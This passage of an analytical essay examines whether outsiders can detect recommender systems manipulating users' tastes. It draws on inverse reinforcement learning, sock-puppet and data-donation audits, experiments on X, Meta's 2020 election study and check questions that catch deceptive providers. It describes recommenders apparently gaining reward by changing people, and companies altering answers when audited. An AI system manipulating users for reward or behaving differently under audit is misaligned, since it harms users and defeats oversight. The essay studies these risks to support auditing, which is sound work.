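While there are only three items, a recommender will always show them in the order A, B, C, whether it ranks by clicks, by how long people stay, or by average minutes per showing. An outsider could watch these lists for years without learning which objective produced them.

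Item D, which many people click on and quickly leave, takes a different position in each of the three rankings. Ranking by clicks gives A, D, B, C. Ranking by how long people stay gives A, B, C, D, and ranking by average minutes per showing gives A, B, D, C. A platform that puts D above B is rewarding something that looks like clickbait.

One extra item doesn't determine the objective exactly, though. Suppose the score is the click rate in percentage points plus $\lambda$ times the minutes people stay, and the company keeps $\lambda$ secret. B then ranks above D if $\lambda$ is more than about 1.7, and D ranks above C if $\lambda$ is less than 15. Any $\lambda$ in that range gives the order A, B, D, C, and so does ranking by average minutes per showing. Adding an item with a 35% click rate that people stay on for one minute would narrow the range further, because it ranks above B only if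 $\lambda$ is below 5.

Premise 3 is therefore true of any fixed set of recommendations, but an outsider who can choose the items can rule out many objectives. Doing this requires knowing each item's click rate and viewing time, which the company has and outsiders mostly don't. Real formulas can also have hundreds of terms, as the workshop of platform staff reported, so an outsider would need far more than one or two well-chosen items.

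### What behaviour reveals about an objective

The general version of this problem, inferring an agent's objective from its behavior, is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly used it to learn what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent that pursues a reward.

Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many sets of rewards may fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by ten, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does.

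The rest of the ambiguity matters, but experiments can reduce it. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y on the way is too. An experimenter can settle the question by moving the walls so that the agent must choose between a long walk to x and a short walk to y.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need surprisingly few experiments. The experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of situations, or states, and keeps the winners until only the most rewarding state is left. Doing the same with the losers finds the least rewarding one. The agent then chooses, for every other state, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds reveals where each state lies on the scale. For $d$ states and an acceptable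 error of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as fast as

$$\log(d/\varepsilon)$$

because each experiment can test many states at once. With 1,000 states, it takes about 10 rounds to find the best, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to place all the others to within 1% of the scale.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points and five others were worth 1. The best method that used a single maze had an average error of more than 5 points on the square it judged worst. Observing the agent in a series of well-chosen mazes recovered the rewards effectively.

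*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an agent's behaviour in two suitably different environments is enough to determine its reward up to an added constant, if its objective also favours some randomness in its choices.

These results are less helpful to an outside auditor than they seem. They depend on the agent having the rules of each new environment and computing the best way to behave there. A recommender trained on millions of real users doesn't do this when an auditor creates fifty fake accounts that react in unusual ways. The accounts give it unusual histories as input but hardly change its predictions of how people will respond. The company could retrain the recommender on different data and compare the results, which is much closer to the experiments in the theory.

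Other limits remain however good the observation is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who sees everything an agent does in one environment. If the agent usually but not always picks the better option, and the observer has correctly modelled how it chooses, the observer can learn enough to rank every possible strategy in that environment. If the agent always picks the best option, the observer can generally learn only which strategies are best. Neither guarantee holds if the environment changes or the agent starts to discount future rewards differently.

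An invented pair of recommenders shows why this matters for repairs. The first earns a reward $r_t$ for the minutes a user watches in session $t$. The second earns the same reward plus a bonus that depends on how outraged the user is, $\Phi_t$:

$$r'_t = r_t + 0.9\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

If both recommenders plan indefinitely and count each session as worth 0.9 of the one before, the second objective's bonuses cancel out over time. They leave only $-\Phi_0$, the negative of the user's initial outrage, which no recommendation can change. The two recommenders will therefore favour exactly the same strategies, and an outsider can't tell them apart by watching them, even though the second objective looks like an instruction to make people angry. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that bonuses of this form never change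 which strategies are best.

Suppose the company tries to make its recommender safer by shortening its horizon, so that each session counts half as much as the one before. If the bonus formula stays the same, the bonuses no longer cancel. The second recommender gains 0.4 points for each unit of outrage in the next session, 0.2 in the one after, and so on. This gives it a new incentive to make people angry, which the first recommender doesn't have. An outsider who knew only how the system behaved before the change couldn't have predicted whether the change would create this incentive.

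No company is likely to write that particular bonus. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show how often an outsider's inference would go badly wrong. However, they apply even to very small changes in the environment or in discounting.

An observer also needs the right model of how the agent turns its objective into behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that an inference which assumes perfect choices isn't robust to any error in that assumption. Their standard model of imperfect choices can tolerate a wrong estimate of how random the agent is, but no other error if the aim is to recover the full ranking of strategies. Recommenders are hard to model this way because companies insert advertisements, apply special rules and train on limited data. The 2022 paper notes that combining different kinds of data may remove some of the ambiguity, so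 a leaked document could be more useful to someone who also has a record of recommendations.

### Measuring harm without knowing the objective

Someone can count drinks in the bar without knowing the owner's motives. Similarly, if outsiders can measure whether a recommender harms people, premise 1 seems to be false. For example, Luo and colleagues could tell that the Chinese bedtime campaign had backfired without seeing everything inside the recommender.

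Pasquale takes a similar view in a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, written in response to the claim that algorithms are too complex to regulate. Even if nobody can understand an algorithm, he argues, lawmakers can inspect the data that goes into it, restrict what companies use it for, and regulate its results. For example, he opposes using health data in credit scores, however complex the scoring system is.

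One reply is that outsiders can't easily measure harm either, because they usually need the platform's cooperation. Luo and colleagues had a comparison between randomly chosen groups of users. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a recommender changed people or they would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues (2023) add that slow changes might go unnoticed unless someone is looking for them.

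Measuring harm doesn't identify its cause. A regulator might ban reinforcement learning, for example, when retraining or product tests caused the harm. Someone who knew how the company trained and tested its recommender could choose a better remedy the first time.

But a regulator that chooses the wrong remedy can correct the mistake if the measurements continue. It could require one change, check whether users regret less of their viewing, and require another if they don't. This trial and error is slower than diagnosis and leaves users exposed in the meantime, but it is better than guesswork. So I think the objection succeeds against premise 1 as it stands. Knowing the objective makes prevention easier, but outsiders can't do without a reliable way to measure the effects.

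### Engineers can't read a trained model either

Another objection is that disclosure wouldn't end the guessing, because a company's own engineers can't fully explain what a trained model does. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* helps to separate the issues by distinguishing three kinds of opacity. Applied to recommenders, they look like this:

| Kind of opacity | Example | What could reduce it |
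|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | The company doesn't publish its multipliers | Disclosure or confidential inspection |
| Technical illiteracy | Most users couldn't follow the code if they had it | Experts who examine it for them |
| The nature and scale of machine learning | Engineers can see every learned weight without knowing what the weights do together | Simpler models, or tests of behaviour |

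Pasquale's 2015 book treats secrecy as a bigger obstacle than complexity at technology companies. Albanie and colleagues emphasize complexity more. They point out that financial regulators have sometimes asked to see trading algorithms, but say this has limited value when nobody can interpret the algorithms.

Both can be right, because engineers can learn about a model's effects without understanding how it works inside. Facebook's staff learned what their quality terms did by comparing groups of users. They could also see the company's targets and the multipliers, which people had chosen and written down. Secrecy keeps all this information from outsiders, even when no one could interpret the learned weights.

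Albanie and colleagues consider four ways to regulate algorithms that are hard to interpret:

- **Require explanations.** The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. This could push companies towards simpler models, which would be less capable of third-order manipulation. But researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable, so the requirement might achieve little.
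- **Require guarantees about behaviour.** Designers of autopilots use approximate models of flight to keep aircraft out of dangerous conditions. There is no comparably reliable model of how people's tastes change.
- **Build in ethical rules.** Albanie and colleagues think this is extremely difficult at present.
- **Restrict feedback.** A partial firewall would limit what the algorithm can learn about users' reactions. They recommend this as a short-term measure, while warning that too strict a firewall would stop companies from improving their services.

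The firewall is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing the objective, but it has to block the right information. A firewall that hid users' histories but not their viewing times would cause the same mistake as in the retraining example, where the recommender couldn't tell newcomers from people it had already changed. The firewall would also have to block the later viewing times, and someone would need access to check that it did.

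### Knowing the objective doesn't settle the behaviour

The guesswork argument also holds only if knowing the objective would reveal whether the recommender manipulates people. Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. A system's behaviour also depends on its training data and the rest of its set-up, and it may never learn to act on an incentive. They also cite experiments in which systems that performed perfectly in training pursued different goals in unfamiliar environments.

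An inspector who saw the objective could still misjudge whether the recommender was changing people's tastes. If the objective rewarded long-term viewing, the inspector might wrongly conclude that the recommender was changing tastes to get it. Krueger and colleagues' cooperation game shows that an inspector could also wrongly rule this out because the objective was short-sighted.

The objective is still useful evidence, though it can't replace testing. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of manipulation to come from incentives in training, so an inspector who knows the incentives has a better idea of what to test for. If the objective counts viewing over several months, for example, a week-long test could easily miss the problem.

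### What remains of the argument

The original argument puts too much weight on the objective. Outsiders can sometimes narrow it down, they can sometimes measure harm without it, and they would still need to test the recommender if they had it. A better version is about who can run the tests:

1. To prevent efficiency-driven manipulation, people need to detect it and check that a repair keeps working as the recommender changes.
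2. This often requires comparing different versions of the recommender, or users who did and didn't receive its recommendations, over long periods.
3. The company can make these comparisons routinely, while outsiders can make only limited ones without its cooperation.
4. Therefore, as long as the company keeps this ability and its results to itself, outsiders may find some manipulation, but they can't rule it out or be confident that a repair has removed it.

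This conclusion is weaker than saying that everything is guesswork, and it implies that an audit can provide better evidence of a problem than of its absence. An auditor who finds item D ranked above item B has evidence that the platform promotes clickbait. But if B is ranked above D, the auditor has learned only about those two items in the current version of the recommender, and may have to start again after the next retraining.

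## What can outsiders learn from what the algorithm recommends?

Researchers have tested Twitter, X, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon from the outside, mostly without the companies' help. To show efficiency-driven manipulation this way, they would need evidence for three links: the ranking changes what people see, what people see changes their feelings, opinions or habits, and those changes bring the recommender more reward. No single method covers all three. Each result also applies only to one version of a platform, and a company can change its recommender at any time, even during a study.

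### Fake accounts

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that pose as users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) contrasts it with crowdsourced audits, which rely on human participants. The auditor decides what each fake account watches, likes and skips, and so can test, for example, what the recommender shows an account that skips betting videos. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that fake accounts can also reveal what a recommender tends to show before a real person's habits have shaped the feed.

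A fair comparison needs accounts that differ in only one respect, but this is hard to arrange because every account gets different videos from the start. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) solved this for TikTok's mobile app by cloning accounts. The researchers ran the app on simulated Android phones and intercepted the data it exchanged with TikTok's servers. They could then give a new account the viewing history of an existing one by simulating the same traffic. The recommender treated the clones indistinguishably, so the researchers could make them behave differently and compare the results.

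They used this to test whether users can make TikTok stop showing them something. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account watched 25 search results about cooking, fitness or sports betting. It then watched every video on that topic in its feed and skipped the rest.
2. Four clones of this account signalled a loss of interest. Two skipped videos on the topic, and two watched them and then marked them "Not Interested".
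3. One clone of each kind started watching the topic again, while the others carried on as before.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the test five times for each topic and found that skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the amount of unwanted content. The button usually worked better, but users have to open the share menu or hold down on a video to find it. When clones started watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting.

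The researchers call this a relapse, but by then the clones were watching every video on the topic, which people also do when they have changed their minds. A recommender that relies on viewing can't easily tell someone who is interested in betting again from someone who is trying to stop and has slipped. The audit shows that the earlier signals offered limited protection in such a case, but it doesn't measure how often real users need that protection.

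Researchers can also use fake accounts to track how a feed drifts over days or weeks. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website through US servers, most in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They gave each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, usually with a stance for or against, and used cooking as a neutral comparison. A language model read each video's description and transcript to decide whether the account should watch it.

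The recommender catered much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to the polarising interests other than US politics. Accounts interested in vaccines or climate change tended to get more neutral content. In US politics, the feeds gradually moved towards left-leaning videos. An earlier audit, from around the 2024 US election, found that TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos, even if they had started with left-leaning ones.

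These results could all be accurate, because TikTok may have changed its recommender between the audits, or people may have been posting different videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States could explain their result. Audits of YouTube have disagreed too. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning users, and another of 800 political channels that found the recommender favoured mainstream and neutral content.

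### A standard test of whether a recommender obeys

The cloning experiment tested the controls of one app. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test, CtrlBench-Rec, which measures how well a recommender responds to guidance. Its three tasks are getting the recommender to show items from a chosen set, to shift its recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, and to show fewer popular items. The test guides the recommender only through simulated clicks.

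Every interaction with a real platform takes time and risks detection, so the method is designed to use few accounts. It starts with 100 agents controlled by a language model, groups those that behave alike, and combines each group's experience into one new agent, leaving about 26.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on five recommendation models, using film ratings from the research website MovieLens. With every model, the 26 trained agents had found more of the target films after 20 rounds than 26 agents that clicked at random. The largest share they found was 27%, compared with 23% for the random agents. A hundred random agents found more than the trained agents did, but less efficiently.

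Some films were hard to reach. The trained agents found 19.6% of war films in 20 rounds, but only 6.8% of film noir, a genre with just 44 titles. They found 6.4% of romances, although there were 471 of them. The researchers think romances vary so much that clicking on some doesn't point clearly to the rest. Even after 200 rounds, the agents had found only about 55% of their targets.

CtrlBench-Rec tested research models on public datasets, and its results on a live platform are still unknown. Poor user control isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation, since a recommender may have too little data on obscure films. But the test does measure whether users who object to how their tastes have changed can get the recommender to show them something else.

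Sock-puppet audits use fake accounts, which have no feelings or opinions to change, so these audits can test only how ranking affects exposure. Researchers need real people to test how exposure affects feelings and opinions.

### Feeds that users hand over

In data donation, users give researchers records of what a platform showed them. Donated feeds reflect people's real histories, which a fake account can only imitate. If researchers can also collect what the same people would have seen under another ranking, they can tell how the recommender changes what those people see.

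*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm showed people with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers collected the data in February 2023, before Twitter became X and before it published its code. They recruited 806 users in the United States, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

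The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied for the chronological feed. As a rough guide, researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
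| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform. These findings suggest that ranking by engagement can go against what people say they want, at least for politics.

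Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithmic feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences would therefore reduce anger and partisanship, but it might also expose users to fewer opposing views. This evidence is limited because users had only about 20 tweets to choose from, many of them selected by the engagement ranking.

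The study shows how people felt just after reading individual tweets, but not whether the feed had a lasting effect on them. The participants were volunteers who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because the algorithm influences whom people follow. Donated records contain only what the platform showed, so researchers can't see the posts it left out.

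### Public records from an online shop

Researchers can also scrape data that a platform displays publicly, such as product ratings. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to look for signs of manipulation. The idea was that a company profits from users it can predict, so its recommender may make their preferences harder to change.

The study used a measure called barrier-to-exit, which other researchers had developed for film ratings. It estimates how much effort it takes a user to signal that their taste for a category has changed. The first step is to calculate their apparent preference for the category in each period:

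$$c_t = \sum_j m_j \, r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the user's rating of book $j$, from 1 to 5, and $m_j$ is how closely the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. A user who rates a pure thriller 5 and a novel that is half a thriller 4 has a preference of 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for thrillers in that period.

The measure then sets an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average. A user's preference has changed if it falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The barrier-to-exit is the sum of the user's preferences in between.

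Suppose, for simplicity, that the thresholds for thrillers stay fixed at 9 and 2. A reader whose preference falls from 10 to 6 to 1 has a barrier of 6. A second reader, who loses interest more slowly, goes through 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1 and has a barrier of 7 + 5 + 4 = 16.

Rystrøm calculated the barrier for about 51,000 users, controlling for how many ratings they made, since more ratings mean a higher sum. The barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the 20 years.

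Rystrøm doesn't consider this a "smoking gun", and there are good reasons for caution. The data contain ratings but no recommendations, so they can't show that the recommender caused the trend. Amazon's range of books and its customers also changed a great deal in 20 years, and there is no comparison group that shopped without a recommender. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting whether people get stuck, because it counts only those who got out. If a recommender kept some readers on thrillers forever, the calculation would leave them out.

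### Explaining rankings with a substitute model

Scraped data can also help explain why a recommender ranks one item above another. Auditors usually train a substitute model to reproduce the rankings and then test it, since they can query it as often as they like. For example, they vary a product's brand or number of reviews and see how the predicted ranking changes.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, took this approach in an audit of Amazon's product rankings. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the audit with several substitutes. All predicted Amazon's choices with between 69% and 72% accuracy, but their explanations differed. In The Markup's model, the most important feature was whether Amazon owned the brand, followed by product reviews. The order was different in another model of the same type with different settings.

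Suppose all of Amazon's own products in the data have many reviews and all the others have few. One substitute for the algorithm could learn to favour Amazon's own products, and another to favour products with many reviews. They would make the same predictions for every product in the data but disagree about an Amazon product with few reviews, and the data couldn't show which was right.

Rawal and colleagues' method, also called Rule of Thumb, avoids asking about products that don't exist. It measures how much knowing each feature helps to predict the decisions Amazon actually made. To do this, it fits a sum that has to work as well as possible when only some of the features are known:

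$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

$C(x)$ is the recommender's decision about product $x$, and $J$ is the set of features the method is allowed to use. Each $f_j$ is the amount that one feature's value changes the prediction, and $G$ is the starting guess when no features are known. When the decision is yes or no, $F$ turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides random features, so it can't put all its weight on one of two features that carry the same information. In the invented example, it would give equal credit to brand and reviews.

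On the real data, Rule of Thumb also found that Amazon's ownership of the brand was the most important feature. Unlike the substitutes, it found that whether Amazon sold the product mattered too, even for other companies' brands. This could be a sign that Amazon favours its own sales over other merchants'.

Rawal and colleagues are only partly right to argue that nobody can dismiss this finding as a product of the chosen substitute, because the method still fits a model of its own, and a critic could object to that model's simple sum. The method also identifies what predicts a high rank, which may not be what causes it. If products sold by Amazon arrived sooner and the recommender rewarded fast delivery, "sold by Amazon" would predict a high rank even if the recommender ignored the seller. Because product listings describe items and not how customers change, the method can help to identify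 what a recommender favours but can't show a shift in customers' preferences.

### Changing what real people see

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to alter some people's feeds and leave others' unchanged. A browser extension lets them do this without the platform's permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used one to re-rank the "For You" feed on X's website in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign.

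The extension intercepted the feed before it appeared and sent it to a server. There, a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. One experiment moved the flagged posts far down the feed. The other added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full supply of posts. Both experiments had randomly chosen control groups whose feeds kept their order. The study consisted of three days of normal use followed by a week of changes, and 1,256 people completed it.

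Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. The estimates are uncertain, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but these effects were not detectable in the survey afterwards.

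This is good evidence for the second link, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the researchers designed the new ranking themselves, so the experiment shows how a recommender could affect people by promoting hostile posts. Finding out what X's own recommender does requires a different experiment.

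Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment in the summer of 2023, a few months after X first published its code. X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

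This let the researchers compare people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched the algorithm off with those who kept it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
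| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. All the other effects of switching it on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were.

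Some participants also donated the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds. These showed that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and cut posts from news organisations by more than half. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had so little effect because people go on following the accounts it led them to.

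The researchers' explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority, and they may have reacted differently to the algorithm for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

The experiment can't show why X's recommender favoured conservative posts. It might have learned that they were engaging, or the company might have wanted to promote them. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. This makes it less likely that Musk's preferences are the whole explanation, but outsiders still can't tell how much of the effect was deliberate.

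### Why some studies find nothing

Some experiments have found that changing what feeds show people has little or no detectable effect on their political views. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Experiments on YouTube by Liu, Hu and colleagues, cited in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation.

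The Meta experiment switched an algorithm off for people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, even though switching it on had changed people's views. So the Meta result may show that going back to a chronological feed doesn't undo what the algorithm has already done. Short experiments, such as those on YouTube, could also miss changes that take months.

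For these reasons, the null results don't prove that recommenders are harmless, but they aren't evidence of harm either. The results on X cover one platform during an unusual period, and even there the algorithm's own ranking had no detectable effect on polarisation. The effects of recommenders probably depend on the platform, the content available and what the researchers measure.

### Does the recommender gain by changing people?

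The experiments on X are good evidence that ranking changes what people see, and that this can change how they feel, what they think and whom they follow. None of the studies shows that the recommender gets more reward because people have changed, which would distinguish efficiency-driven manipulation from an ordinary side effect.

Gauthier and colleagues come closest. X users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged, and their views changed. But the algorithm also showed them posts with nearly five times as many likes on average. They might have used X more even if their opinions had stayed the same, simply because they enjoyed these posts.

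The earlier example shows what is missing. Calm items got 10 minutes of viewing, while outrage got 8 at first and 14 once it had changed users' tastes. The eventual gain of 4 minutes has two parts:

$$\underbrace{14 - 10}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(8 - 10)}_{\text{different items}} + \underbrace{(14 - 8)}_{\text{changed tastes}}$$

Changing the items reduced watch time by 2 minutes, and changing the user increased it by 6, for a total gain of 4 minutes. If users had liked outrage from the start and watched it for 14 minutes in every session, the total gain would be the same, but none of it would come from changing them. An experiment that only compares engagement under two feeds can't distinguish these cases.

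Piccardi and colleagues found some evidence that a company may gain little from changing users' feelings, at least in the short term. Making people more or less hostile to the other party had no significant effect on how long they spent on X or how often they posted, replied or shared. But the study lasted only a week, which may be too short for a gain to appear. It was also too small to detect slight changes in engagement, which could still matter to a company with millions of users.

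Researchers could measure the gain more directly by keeping two randomly chosen groups on different feeds for several months, then showing both groups the same posts. If one group spent more time on them, its earlier feed must have changed how its members respond. Researchers could do this with a browser extension, but they would probably need many more volunteers than these studies had and would have to try several kinds of posts.

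A positive result would show that changing people benefits the recommender, but the recommender might still be changing them by accident. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare it with a recommender trained where changing people had no such benefit, as Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest. Outsiders can't do this on a live platform without the company's cooperation.

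## Can an audit be trusted when the company controls what the auditor sees?

When researchers depend on a platform's cooperation, a company that recognises an audit could treat the auditor differently from ordinary users. Even an honest company can spoil an audit by changing its recommender halfway through. In both cases, the auditor needs a way to check that the recommender being tested is the one people normally use.

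### The 2020 election experiments

There is a long-running dispute over an experiment in which academics worked with Meta to test chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that from 24 September to 23 December, the researchers showed randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* says that under the terms of the collaboration, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

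As the previous section noted, the chronological feed made people use the platforms less but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. It also showed them more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. The share of untrustworthy content on Facebook was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to protect people from misinformation.

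The following year, *Science*, which had published the paper, printed a critical letter titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment. The paper had not reported these "break-glass" measures, which Meta designed to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. Because of them, the control group used Facebook's normal algorithm for only part of the study.

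Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from over a thousand outlets. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

Outsiders still know little about most of these changes. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, notes that a leaked congressional memo he helped write describes only 12 of the 63. One of them reduced a post's distribution according to how likely software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely would lose 60% of its distribution. Meta withdrew a similar measure for voter fraud claims on 30 November and this one in early December. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the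 experiment.

A rough calculation suggests that the criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy items. An algorithmic feed of the same length would have contained 59.1 during the experiment. If the emergency changes had reduced that number by 24% throughout, the normal algorithm would have shown

$$\frac{59.1}{1 - 0.24} \approx 78$$

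untrustworthy items, which is still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The difference could be larger, because the drop began only 40 days into the experiment. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that a surge of misinformation around the election might have inflated their estimate.

Nobody can correct the finding about attitudes in the same way. If Facebook's normal algorithm polarises people more than the calmer version did, the experiment would not have shown it.

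According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their process and results. They had also warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. *Science* nevertheless published an editorial alongside the letter. The editors wanted to qualify the paper's conclusions more prominently than a letter would, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

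In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the 2023 paper, rejected the charge that research of this kind had given industry partners control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* responded that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The measures had an obvious purpose of their own, and none of this shows that Meta changed its feed to influence the study. But readers of the paper couldn't have known which algorithm the researchers had tested. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics registered their plans in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. They want companies to disclose major changes consistently. Such a record would also help researchers who use browser extensions, because their control groups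 get whatever ranking the platform is using at the time.

### Check questions

Disclosure relies on the company's honesty, so an auditor also needs ways to catch false answers. One way is to ask some questions the auditor already knows the answers to. For a recommender, those answers could come from data that users donate. The auditor would know which video a user had seen first, and could ask the company what its system had recommended.

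Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how likely such questions are to expose a dishonest company. Suppose the audit has $n$ questions and the company alters $m$ of its answers. The auditor includes $k$ check questions, and $q$ is the probability that the company can't distinguish a check question from the rest. The probability of catching at least one altered answer is

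$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

The fraction $qm/n$ is the chance that a single check question exposes the company. If the company alters $m = 20$ of $n = 400$ answers and $q$ is 0.8, this chance is 0.8 × 20/400 = 0.04. With 20 check questions, the auditor catches the company about 56% of the time, because $1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 0.56$. With 100 check questions, this rises to about 98%.

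The table shows how much depends on the number of altered answers. It assumes 400 questions and a $q$ of 0.8.

| Altered answers | 5 check questions | 20 check questions | 100 check questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 20 | 18% | 56% | 98% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company that uses a safer recommender for the entire audit is easy to catch, provided its answers differ from those users normally get. Small changes are much harder to detect and can be enough to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often two groups of people receive a favourable decision. With 200 people in each group, each altered answer changes a group's rate by half a percentage point, so the company can hide a one-point gap by altering two answers.

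Recommenders would also produce false alarms, because a company may have been running an experiment when the user opened the app, or may have retrained its model since. A mismatch is good evidence of dishonesty only if the company has kept enough records to reproduce the original feed. The auditor also has to guess $q$, since only the company knows which questions it has recognised.

### Hiding which answers count

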